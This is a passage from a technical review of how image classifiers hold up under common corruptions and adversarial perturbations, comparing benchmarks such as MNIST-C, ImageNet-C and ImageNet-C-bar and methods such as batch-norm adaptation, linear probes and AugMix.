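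(Gilmer and Hendrycks illustrated the harm with a fall from 85.7% to 55.3% on fog. In the tables of Ford and colleagues, those figures belong to the most severe contrast corruption. On the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%.)

A much simpler method did better than adversarial training on both averages, with a mean accuracy of 82.99% and an mCE of 89. Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies, then trained the network in the ordinary way. Much of adversarial training's gain on this suite may therefore come from ignoring fine detail, which a network can do without learning anything new about the objects in the images.

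But frequency doesn't explain everything. The researchers also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped with real fog if only frequency mattered. Instead, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content.

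### How errors in noise imply adversarial examples

The improvement on noise has a geometric explanation, which Ford and colleagues set out. Suppose a classifier's boundary is flat, so that all the images it gets wrong lie on the far side of a plane. Take an image that it gets right, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

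$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image much further, typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An error rate of only 1% in noise thus implies an adversarial perturbation about 24 times shorter than the noise.

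Random noise in 3,072 dimensions is almost entirely parallel to the decision boundary. Only the component pointing toward the boundary matters, and its typical size is σ, the noise's standard deviation per pixel, regardless of the number of pixels. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into that one direction.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate μ on noisy copies is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem therefore guarantees nearby errors when the error rate in noise is high, but it doesn't guarantee that errors are far away when the rate is low.

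Ford and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy on noisy images as an easy check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them, and none had improved accuracy on noisy images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the connection between adversarial examples and errors in noise but point out that it doesn't explain why noise causes errors. Their own theory could explain both, since noise should damage non-robust features the most. The argument covers Gaussian noise and doesn't predict that adversarial training will help with fog or contrast.

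The theorem still holds on MNIST, although an adversarially trained network's lower accuracy under noise seems to contradict it. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy for an ordinary MNIST network and 78.2% for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which is PGD-A in the MNIST-C results. The theorem concerns the Euclidean length of perturbations, but training protected PGD-A only against perturbations with a limited change to each pixel. Schott and colleagues found that the perturbations needed to fool PGD-A are as small in Euclidean length as those needed to fool undefended networks.

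### Thresholding on MNIST

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three had only one nonzero weight. Such a filter acts on each pixel separately. It computes max(0, αx − β) for a pixel value x, where α and β are constants, so it outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. The rest of the network receives three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different level.

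This works because almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1. The table shows what happens to a black background pixel and a white pixel in a pen stroke. For simplicity, it uses one hard threshold at 0.5, which turns lower values black and the others white. The corruption sizes are illustrative.

| Change | Background, originally 0 | Stroke, originally 1 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
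| Adversarial, at most 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 0.7 or more | Black and white, as before |
| Brightness, adding 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 (the maximum) | Both white |
| Thin fog, adding 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Black and white, as before |
| Thick fog, adding 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Both white |
| Impulse noise, on the pixels it hits | 1 | 0 | May be reversed |

The brightness corruption turns the whole background white, while thick fog whitens only patches of it, which leaves false shapes. Impulse noise changes few pixels, but it flips them between black and white, and a filter that looks at one pixel at a time can't use the neighbours to correct them.

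In the real network, the filters also output how far a pixel is above the threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the brightened background would give 0.1 and the stroke 0.5, so a faint digit would remain on a nonzero background. This may be why PGD-A still classifies 44.64% of brightened digits correctly.

Results on two kinds of noise fit the explanation well. Shot noise grows with brightness, so it leaves a black background black, and PGD-A correctly classifies 98.05% of digits with shot noise. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 lifts a black pixel above 0.5 about 5% of the time, enough to scatter white specks over the background, and PGD-A does much worse.

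Other experiments support the idea that the network learned to threshold because of the attack it trained on. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports thresholding filters in an MNIST network trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel's change, but not in networks trained against perturbations limited by two other measures of size, one of them Euclidean length. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed thresholds and found that adversarial training then needed far fewer images.

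It is less clear how much protection thresholding gives without adversarial training. Madry and colleagues built the robust network's tricks into a network by hand, but an attack fooled it on every test image. Schott and colleagues, however, found that turning each pixel black or white before classification worked almost as well as the adversarially trained network.

Thresholding also can't fully explain the failures on MNIST-C, because the capsule network, which had no adversarial training, fails on brightness and fog too. Nobody has published a similar inspection of Wang and Yu's two networks, though they fail on the same three corruptions as PGD-A and at least one of them was trained with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel.

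Thresholding explains much of the conflict between the benchmarks. On MNIST, a network can resist small perturbations by thresholding pixel values, but several of the corruptions in MNIST-C defeat this strategy. Colour photographs have pixel values across the whole range, so no threshold separates an object from its background. A network trained on CIFAR-10 therefore has to resist small perturbations in some other way, and relying on lower frequencies also helps with many of the noises and blurs in the CIFAR-10 corruption benchmark.

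### Too much invariance

A network can also be insensitive to changes that should alter its output. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that change a digit's correct label but not the network's prediction. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classified it as a 3.

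Their automated method finds the training image of another class that is most similar to a digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moves the digit toward that image as far as the limit allows. The researchers also made some examples by hand. They showed the results to people and counted a success when more than 70% agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the automated method succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

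Researchers had published defences that they claimed worked for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer under any such change for 87% of test digits. On the new images, its labels matched people's for 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones. The guarantee still held, but it made the network keep its original label even when the 0.4 limit allowed the image to become a different digit.

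Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers measure the size of a perturbation. A network whose predictions stay the same under changes large enough to alter an image's true class must get some images wrong. If its predictions are stable only under smaller changes, it may still misclassify images after larger changes that preserve the class, such as shifting a digit sideways. A single size limit can avoid both errors only if every change that preserves the class counts as smaller than every change that alters it. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

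They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist large perturbations. They expect the same trade-off to appear on photographs once networks become robust enough there.

Invariance of this kind would not lower a score on MNIST-C or ImageNet-C. Every corrupted image in those suites keeps its original label, so a network is never penalized for keeping the same prediction when the content has changed. Detecting the problem requires images like the altered 3 that people have relabeled.

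## Does a higher score mean that the features have improved?

A network's labels depend on its learned filters, how it rescales their outputs, and the readout, so changing any of these can raise its corruption score. If researchers can raise the score without changing the learned weights, the original low score did not mean that the network lacked useful features.

### Rescaling the filters' outputs

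Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalization, which keeps their internal quantities on a standard scale. A convolutional layer turns an image into a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly one filter responds at every position. During training, the network handles images in batches. For each feature map, it calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the responses over all positions and all images in the batch, and replaces each response z with

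$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}}$$

The network then multiplies ẑ by a learned scale, adds a learned shift, and often sets negative results to zero before the next layer. After training, it uses averages of μ and σ² stored from the training images instead of calculating them from the current batch, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

The stored averages can be badly wrong for corrupted images. Suppose an edge-detecting filter outputs 14 at edges, which make up half of the positions in clean photographs, and 6 elsewhere. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, so normalization (ignoring the learned scale and shift) gives +1 for an edge and −1 for no edge. If fog cuts every response to a quarter, the outputs are 3.5 and 1.5. Normalizing with the stored averages turns these into about −1.6 and −2.1, and both become zero when negative values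 are set to zero. The filter still detects the edges, but the later layers no longer receive that information. Normalizing with the foggy images' own mean and standard deviation, 2.5 and 1, restores the values to +1 and −1.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tried this on ImageNet-C. They calculated new statistics from the corrupted images, without using labels or changing any learned weight. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Batches of eight images were enough to reach an mCE of 65.0%. For small batches, they mixed the new mean μ_t, from n corrupted images, with the stored mean μ_s:

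$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They did the same for the variance. N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With this mixture, even a single image lowered mCE to 71.4%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

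The gain shows that many of the learned filters still respond to useful patterns in corrupted images, but their outputs are on a scale that the later layers can't use. Schneider and colleagues write that differences in means and variances can mostly explain the loss of accuracy, but their figures for ResNet-50 don't support that. It classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, so corruption lowers its accuracy by 36.9 points, and the new statistics recover 11.5 of them, less than a third. Some of the remaining loss may well come from fragile features, though no encoder could recover all of it, because the most severe corruptions destroy information.

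The statistics are also part of the encoder, so replacing them changes the representation φ(x). The original representation of a foggy image was worse for the readout, even though the filters were still useful.

### Which gains survive the repair?

New statistics also help show what a training method has changed. If a method's advantage disappears once every network has suitable statistics, the method may mostly have been correcting the scale. The table compares ResNet-50s trained in different ways, using mCE figures from Schneider and colleagues. ANT trains on noise chosen to be hard for the network, and "stylized" images are photographs given the textures of paintings.

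| Training method | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, new statistics | Lead over ordinary training, stored | Lead, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Stylized images | 69.3 | 59.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 53.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| ANT and stylized images | 60.7 | 53.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 23.1 | 16.8 |

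ANT beats AugMix by 1.9 points with stored statistics, but AugMix beats ANT by 2.6 points with new statistics. Adding stylized images to ANT helps by 2.7 points with stored statistics and not at all with new ones. Leads tend to shrink when there is less error left to remove, but AugMix keeps nearly all of its lead, so its benefit probably doesn't depend only on how much error there is to remove.

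The same comparison is revealing for a much larger training set. A ResNeXt-101 network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 51.7%, against 66.6% for the same design trained only on ImageNet. New statistics left the first almost unchanged, at 51.6%, and lowered the second to 56.7%. About two-thirds of the advantage of the extra data therefore disappeared. (Whether those images already included similar corruptions is a separate question.)

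A failed repair is harder to interpret. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, new statistics lowered ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because the images in a batch no longer shared a common shift. The individual images were no worse than before, so the failure can't mean that their features had vanished. The images in ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, also lack a common shift, and that alone could explain why new statistics lowered the error rate there only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The researchers concluded that the main problem on ObjectNet was the features themselves, which may be true, but the small improvement doesn't establish it.

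Batch normalization doesn't cause the problem either. ResNet-50s built without it had mCEs of about 72%, slightly better than the standard network but much worse than the repaired one. They may be affected by the same changes of scale, but they have no stored averages that researchers can easily replace.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the encoder fixed and replaced only the readout. One of their tests was Waterbirds, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite images with water or land backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background alone predicts the label about 95% of the time.

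An ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers replaced its readout with a new linear one trained on a small set of images in which the four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the entire network to perform better on its weakest group. Mean accuracy fell to 94.2% because the new readout relied less on the background as a clue.

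In another version of the experiment, the training images never showed a bird against the wrong background. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the lowest accuracy was about 94%. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features. But networks trained from scratch gave similar results on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. A new readout could usually identify the harder object even when the original network had relied almost entirely on the digit. This did not hold when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training and the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or truck, because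 the encoder had not learned the harder features well enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models do poorly on these benchmarks mainly because of the weights on the features, not the features themselves. An 18-point improvement on Waterbirds with no change to the encoder is strong evidence for this. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which also applied the method to medical data, found that a network could improve on its worst group and still be susceptible to misleading cues. A better worst-group score therefore doesn't prove that the new readout ignores such cues.

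### What a linear probe can show

The new readouts on Waterbirds were linear probes, and the result of a linear probe means different things depending on the images used to train it. Training a probe on corrupted images tests whether a linear rule can still separate the classes. If the probe is instead trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the rule it learned from the clean images must also still work. If a corruption shifts all the representations together, only the probe trained on corrupted images is likely to do well.

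In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained their probes on clean images. Meta trained DINOv3, an encoder with 7 billion parameters, on about 1.7 billion images without labels. The researchers froze it and several rival encoders, trained a linear probe on each using ImageNet's training photographs, and tested the probes on several sets of images. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives mCE (lower is better). "Renditions" are artistic depictions of ImageNet's objects.

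| Encoder | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 91.1 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 81.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 27.1 | 83.8 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 29.5 | 82.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 92.2 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 31.2 | 75.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 | 85.2 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 | 67.6 |

DINOv3's mCE corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15% on corrupted images, only about four points above its error rate on clean ones. PEcore and SigLIP 2 both do better on clean photographs, so clean accuracy doesn't explain DINOv3's lead. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since Web-DINO also has 7 billion parameters and EVA-CLIP has 18 billion.

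The probes make the comparison fairer because every encoder gets the same kind of readout, trained on the same labelled images. But an ordinary ResNet-50 also has a linear readout trained on clean ImageNet photographs, so this is essentially the usual ImageNet-C test applied to a frozen encoder. When SigLIP 2 scores worse than DINOv3, we can't tell from the test whether SigLIP 2's features contain less information about the corrupted objects or whether the readout trained on clean images no longer fits those features. SigLIP 2 is 11 points better than DINOv2 on renditions and 6 points worse on ImageNet-C, so neither has the better features for every purpose.

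Training probes on corrupted images helps distinguish weaker features from a mismatch between clean training images and noisy test images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested several encoders this way on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise at the highest severity. A DINOv3 encoder scored 88.4%, compared with 98.8% on clean CIFAR-10, and a supervised vision transformer (ViT) scored 74.5%, compared with 94.9%. Both encoders have 307 million parameters. A mismatch can't explain the lower scores because the probes were trained on the same noise, although the smaller training set (8,000 images instead of 50,000) may have contributed.

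A smaller ViT reached 89.6% when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights on the noisy images, so the noise hadn't destroyed the information needed to identify the objects either. This suggests that the larger ViT's frozen features made them harder to identify, and that DINOv3's features were better under this corruption.

Even this kind of probe is limited, because it can find information that the original network never used, as the new readout did on Waterbirds, and can miss information that only a nonlinear readout could extract. It also doesn't show which cues it uses, so it could still be identifying boats from the water behind them.

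### Which layer should the probe use?

The final representation may also poorly reflect what the rest of the encoder contains. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained probes on the inner layers of frozen networks. With probes trained only on clean images, the best inner layer scored 2 to 5 points higher than the last layer on CIFAR-10-C. However, they used some corrupted images to choose that layer, so the method had some information about the corruptions.

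When the probes were also trained on corrupted images, the best inner layer of a ResNet-18 had a lead of 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. The lead was only 1.3 points for a ViT, and on CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with 100 classes, the ViT's inner layers were 0.2 points worse. Inner layers can therefore be more useful, but not for every network and dataset.

Odonnat and colleagues examined the question in more detail for 15 vision transformers, probing eight points within each of the repeated blocks that make up a transformer. They trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five corruptions at three severities. As the corruption became more severe, the best location outperformed the final output by a wider margin, and the best depth moved earlier in the network.

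Those gains are upper limits, because the researchers used test accuracy to pick the best location. The best location was most often inside the feedforward part of a block, where the vector is usually longer than the final one (4,096 numbers instead of 1,024 in the 307-million-parameter ViT). Some of the gain may come from giving the probe more numbers, although Uselis and Oh found similar benefits from inner layers after controlling for vector length.

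This pattern probably arises because later layers specialize in the original training task. They give images of the same class similar representations and discard differences that didn't matter for that task, some of which may matter when conditions change. A method could therefore raise a corruption score by preserving more of what the earlier layers already computed, without improving those layers' features.

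### Texture, shape and corruption

Researchers can test which cues a network uses by putting two cues in conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) did this with style transfer, which redraws one image using the textures of another. One test image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, so a network's choice between "cat" and "elephant" shows whether it relied on shape or texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave this image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. ImageNet-trained networks tended to classify such images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

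A network's shape bias is the share of these decisions in which it follows the shape. Training on stylized photographs, in which the original textures no longer help identify the object, can greatly increase this share. Noise and blur damage fine texture more than outlines, so increasing shape bias seemed a promising way to make networks more robust to corruption. Training on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images did improve performance on corrupted images.

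But the two improvements don't reliably go together. The table shows results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected for ResNet-50s. In the last two rows, the encoder was trained only on ordinary ImageNet, and they retrained only the readout. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give accuracy.

| Training images | Shape bias | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
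| Stylized | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary and stylized | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary and stylized, then ordinary | 20.5 | 76.8 | 42.3 |
| Readout only: stylized | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Readout only: ordinary and stylized | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias does slightly worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one. The network in the fourth row has a slightly weaker shape bias than the ordinary one but is 2.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. The networks in the third and fifth rows have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies on ImageNet-C differ by nine points.

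Shape bias may still help. Between clean and corrupted images, the network trained only on stylized images loses 22 points of accuracy, while the ordinary network loses 36, so the stylized-only network's low accuracy on ImageNet-C partly reflects its low accuracy in general. However, the table gives little reason to think that shape bias produced the gains from mixed training. Stylizing also alters the training images strongly, and learning to classify them could improve corruption robustness in the same way as other data augmentation.

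The fifth row also shows that shape bias depends on the readout as well as the encoder. A new readout raised it from 21.4% to 34.0% while the features stayed the same. The ordinary encoder already contained information about shape, but the original readout gave it less weight.

### What to measure besides accuracy

The right measurements depend on what a researcher means by "robust". If the claim is that features still predict the label under corruption, three probe results are more informative than one. Suppose a linear probe trained on clean images scores 95% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, and another trained on corrupted images scores 85% on new images with the same corruption. About 25 points of the 35-point loss occur because the first probe no longer fits the features of corrupted images. The other 10 occur because class information has become harder to extract linearly.

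To tell whether the encoder is responsible for those 10 points, researchers also need to know how well a network can do when all its weights are trained on the corruption. On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer's network classified images with each corruption almost perfectly after training on that corruption, so a much lower probe score there would suggest that the encoder is the cause. Researchers should train the probes on the same number of images in each condition and choose which layer to probe before looking at the test results.

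For networks with batch normalization, Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores with the statistics stored during training, with statistics from eight test images, and with statistics from the full test set. If a new method scores higher only with the stored statistics, its advantage may come mostly from better-scaled activations rather than better features.

Testing whether features are invariant to corruption requires measuring the representation itself. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) tracks "feature stability", the average cosine similarity between the representations of a clean image and its corrupted copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ. An encoder that gives every image the same representation would also get a perfect score, so stability needs to be compared with the similarity between representations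 of different images.

Uselis and Oh build such a comparison into their sensitivity score. For layer l, it is

$$\mathrm{sens}_l=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{dist}_l(\text{training},\text{test})}{\mathrm{dist}_l(\text{training},\text{training})}\right|$$

where dist is the average squared distance between the representations of images from the two sets. If training images are 10 apart on average and corrupted test images are 14 away from them, the score is 0.4. A score of zero means that the test images are no further from the training images than those are from one another. This still doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a corruption that made every 3 look like an 8 and every 8 look like a 3 could leave the average distance unchanged. A probe would catch that error.

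Researchers can also deliberately change the representation and check whether the score changes. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained "teacher" networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, then trained "student" networks on clean CIFAR-100 images while making the similarities among the students' representations resemble those among the teacher's. The students' accuracy on a mixture of clean and corrupted images rose by about 4.5 points on average, even though neither the teachers nor the students had trained on the test corruptions. Copying the teacher's individual feature values at the same layers raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points. This is better evidence of a link between representations and robustness than a correlation between the two, though the comparison covers only three network designs.

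None of these measurements is enough to show that a network uses the same cues as people. Researchers also need images in which the cues conflict, such as cats with elephant skin or birds against the wrong background, and people's answers to the same images.

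## Do gains carry over to corruptions outside the suite?

A better score on ImageNet-C is most useful if the network has also improved on corruptions outside the suite. Mu and Gilmer's hold-one-out experiment on MNIST-C suggested that gains often don't carry over to unseen corruptions, but they had trained on a simple mixture of ready-made corruptions. Other researchers designed data augmentation methods to raise scores on ImageNet-C while keeping its corruptions out of the training data.

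### Two methods built for the benchmark

The best known is AugMix. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, started from the observation that networks tend to memorize the particular distortions they train on. They wanted to vary the training images so much that memorizing wouldn't help. But applying many operations in a row soon makes a photograph unrecognizable, so they mix several lightly altered copies instead. For each training image, AugMix does the following:

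1. It builds three chains of one to three operations, picked at random from a list of nine. The operations include rotating the image, shifting it and reducing its number of colour levels, and most have a random strength.
2. It applies each chain to its own copy of the image and averages the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original image, again in random proportions.

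AugMix does this twice per image, and the network then classifies the original and both altered versions. Training minimizes

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,M\big)$$

where L is the usual loss on the original image, p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the network gives the three versions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The JS term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all three predictions agree, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

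Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. (Measured from Hendrycks and Dietterich's 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the improvement is 8.3 points rather than 12.2.)

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut a network's error rate from 26.9% to 11.2%. Applying one random chain per image, without mixing or the penalty, lowered the error rate to 17.0%, so variety alone accounts for most of the gain.

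Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) use a simpler method, Patch Gaussian, in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. It adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of each training image. Adding noise to the whole image had improved robustness to noise but lowered clean accuracy, while Cutout, which blanks out a square, had raised clean accuracy without improving robustness. Patch Gaussian was meant to combine the two benefits.

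Lopes and colleagues chose Patch Gaussian's patch size and noise strength by testing on Gaussian noise, which is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, though they said this would avoid overfitting to the benchmark. On a version of ImageNet-C without the extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian lowered mCE to 87.2%, from a baseline of 100% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they left the noise corruptions out of the average, mCE fell only to 96.9%.

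### Similar without being identical

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that keeping the exact test corruptions out of training isn't enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on images overlaid with randomly altered copies of themselves, as in AugMix, using one basic type of operation for each network. They tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had been trained on. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better than an ordinary network, but those trained with colour operations did no better.

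Averaging shifted copies of an image blurs it. If a row of pixels across an edge has values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, shifting it right by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and by two gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of the three rows is 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, which is what a camera would record if it moved steadily across the edge during the exposure. AugMix shifts images and averages them, so some of its training images look motion-blurred even though it has no blur operation.

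### Measuring the similarity

To study this more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two image operations are. They described an operation t by its average effect on a network's representation of an image:

$$v(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\varphi(t(x))-\varphi(x)\big]$$

Here φ is the encoder of a network trained with only standard cropping and mirroring, and the average covers a fixed sample of images. Two operations count as similar if their vectors v are close, even if the operations change the pixels differently.

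An augmentation scheme such as AugMix can produce a huge number of operations, so it corresponds to a cloud of points rather than a single one. Mintun and colleagues define the minimal sample distance between a scheme and a corruption as

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|\,v(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[v(c)\big]\Big\|$$

where A is a random sample of operations from the scheme (100,000 in their experiments) and C is the corruption, averaged over its random variations. The result is the distance from the centre of the corruption to the nearest operation in the sample.

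The minimal sample distance uses the operation nearest to the corruption because a scheme's average can be misleading. Suppose that v has only two components and that a corruption lies at (10, 0). If half of a scheme's operations are at (10, 0) and half at (−10, 0), their average is (0, 0), the same as for a scheme that never changes the image. The distance between averages is therefore 10 for both schemes, although the first trains the network on something just like the corruption half of the time. The minimal sample distance is 0 for the first scheme and 10 for the second.

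Mintun and colleagues confirmed this with networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew steadily. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero, apparently because a network can learn a lot from rare examples.

### Does distance predict error?

Mintun and colleagues trained a separate network with each possible subset of AugMix's nine operations (2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes). For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they compared each scheme's distance from the corruption with its network's error rate using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes have the same order by distance as by error rate. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG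 compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Adding an operation to a scheme brought it closer to some corruptions than to others. Horizontal shifts brought it much closer to motion blur and hardly any closer to impulse noise, while solarizing, which inserts bright pixels, did the reverse. A scheme with more operations tends to be closer to every corruption, and it might also reduce errors for some other reason, but these effects were more specific than the number of operations alone would suggest.

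In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied the similarity directly. They drew 100,000 random operations from AugMix and ranked them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Training on only about 100 of the closest operations raised accuracy by around one point at most compared with training on all of AugMix, while using only the most distant ones lowered it by about five points. This is stronger evidence that similarity matters than the correlations are.

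Some of the benefit may come from rescaling features rather than learning new ones. When Mintun and colleagues kept a trained network's weights fixed and recalculated only its batch normalization statistics on the augmented images, distance still predicted error, though less well.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

If augmentation helps mainly with corruptions that resemble it, methods developed for ImageNet-C should do worse on corruptions unlike those in the suite. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, and kept the images interpretable to people at every severity.

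Choosing the corruptions most distant from those in ImageNet-C might have selected only the hardest ones. The researchers therefore assembled 100,000 candidate suites of ten corruptions, on each of which an ordinarily trained network had an average error within 1% of its average error on ImageNet-C. In each suite, they measured how far every new corruption was from the nearest one in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that added the most distance on average, including checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and the rippling distortion of light through water. They settled on this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

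The table gives ResNet-50 error rates in percent and each method's gain over ordinary training in percentage points. DeepAugment alters images by changing their representations inside another network.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
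| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on those in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about 13%. ANT is slightly ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but behind it on ImageNet-C-bar.

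Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Their error rates weren't consistently higher on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, with differences ranging from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher. This makes it less likely that the new suite is simply harder. The comparison isn't a perfect control, because the five models differ in many ways and one of them, Noisy Student, does use augmentation in training.

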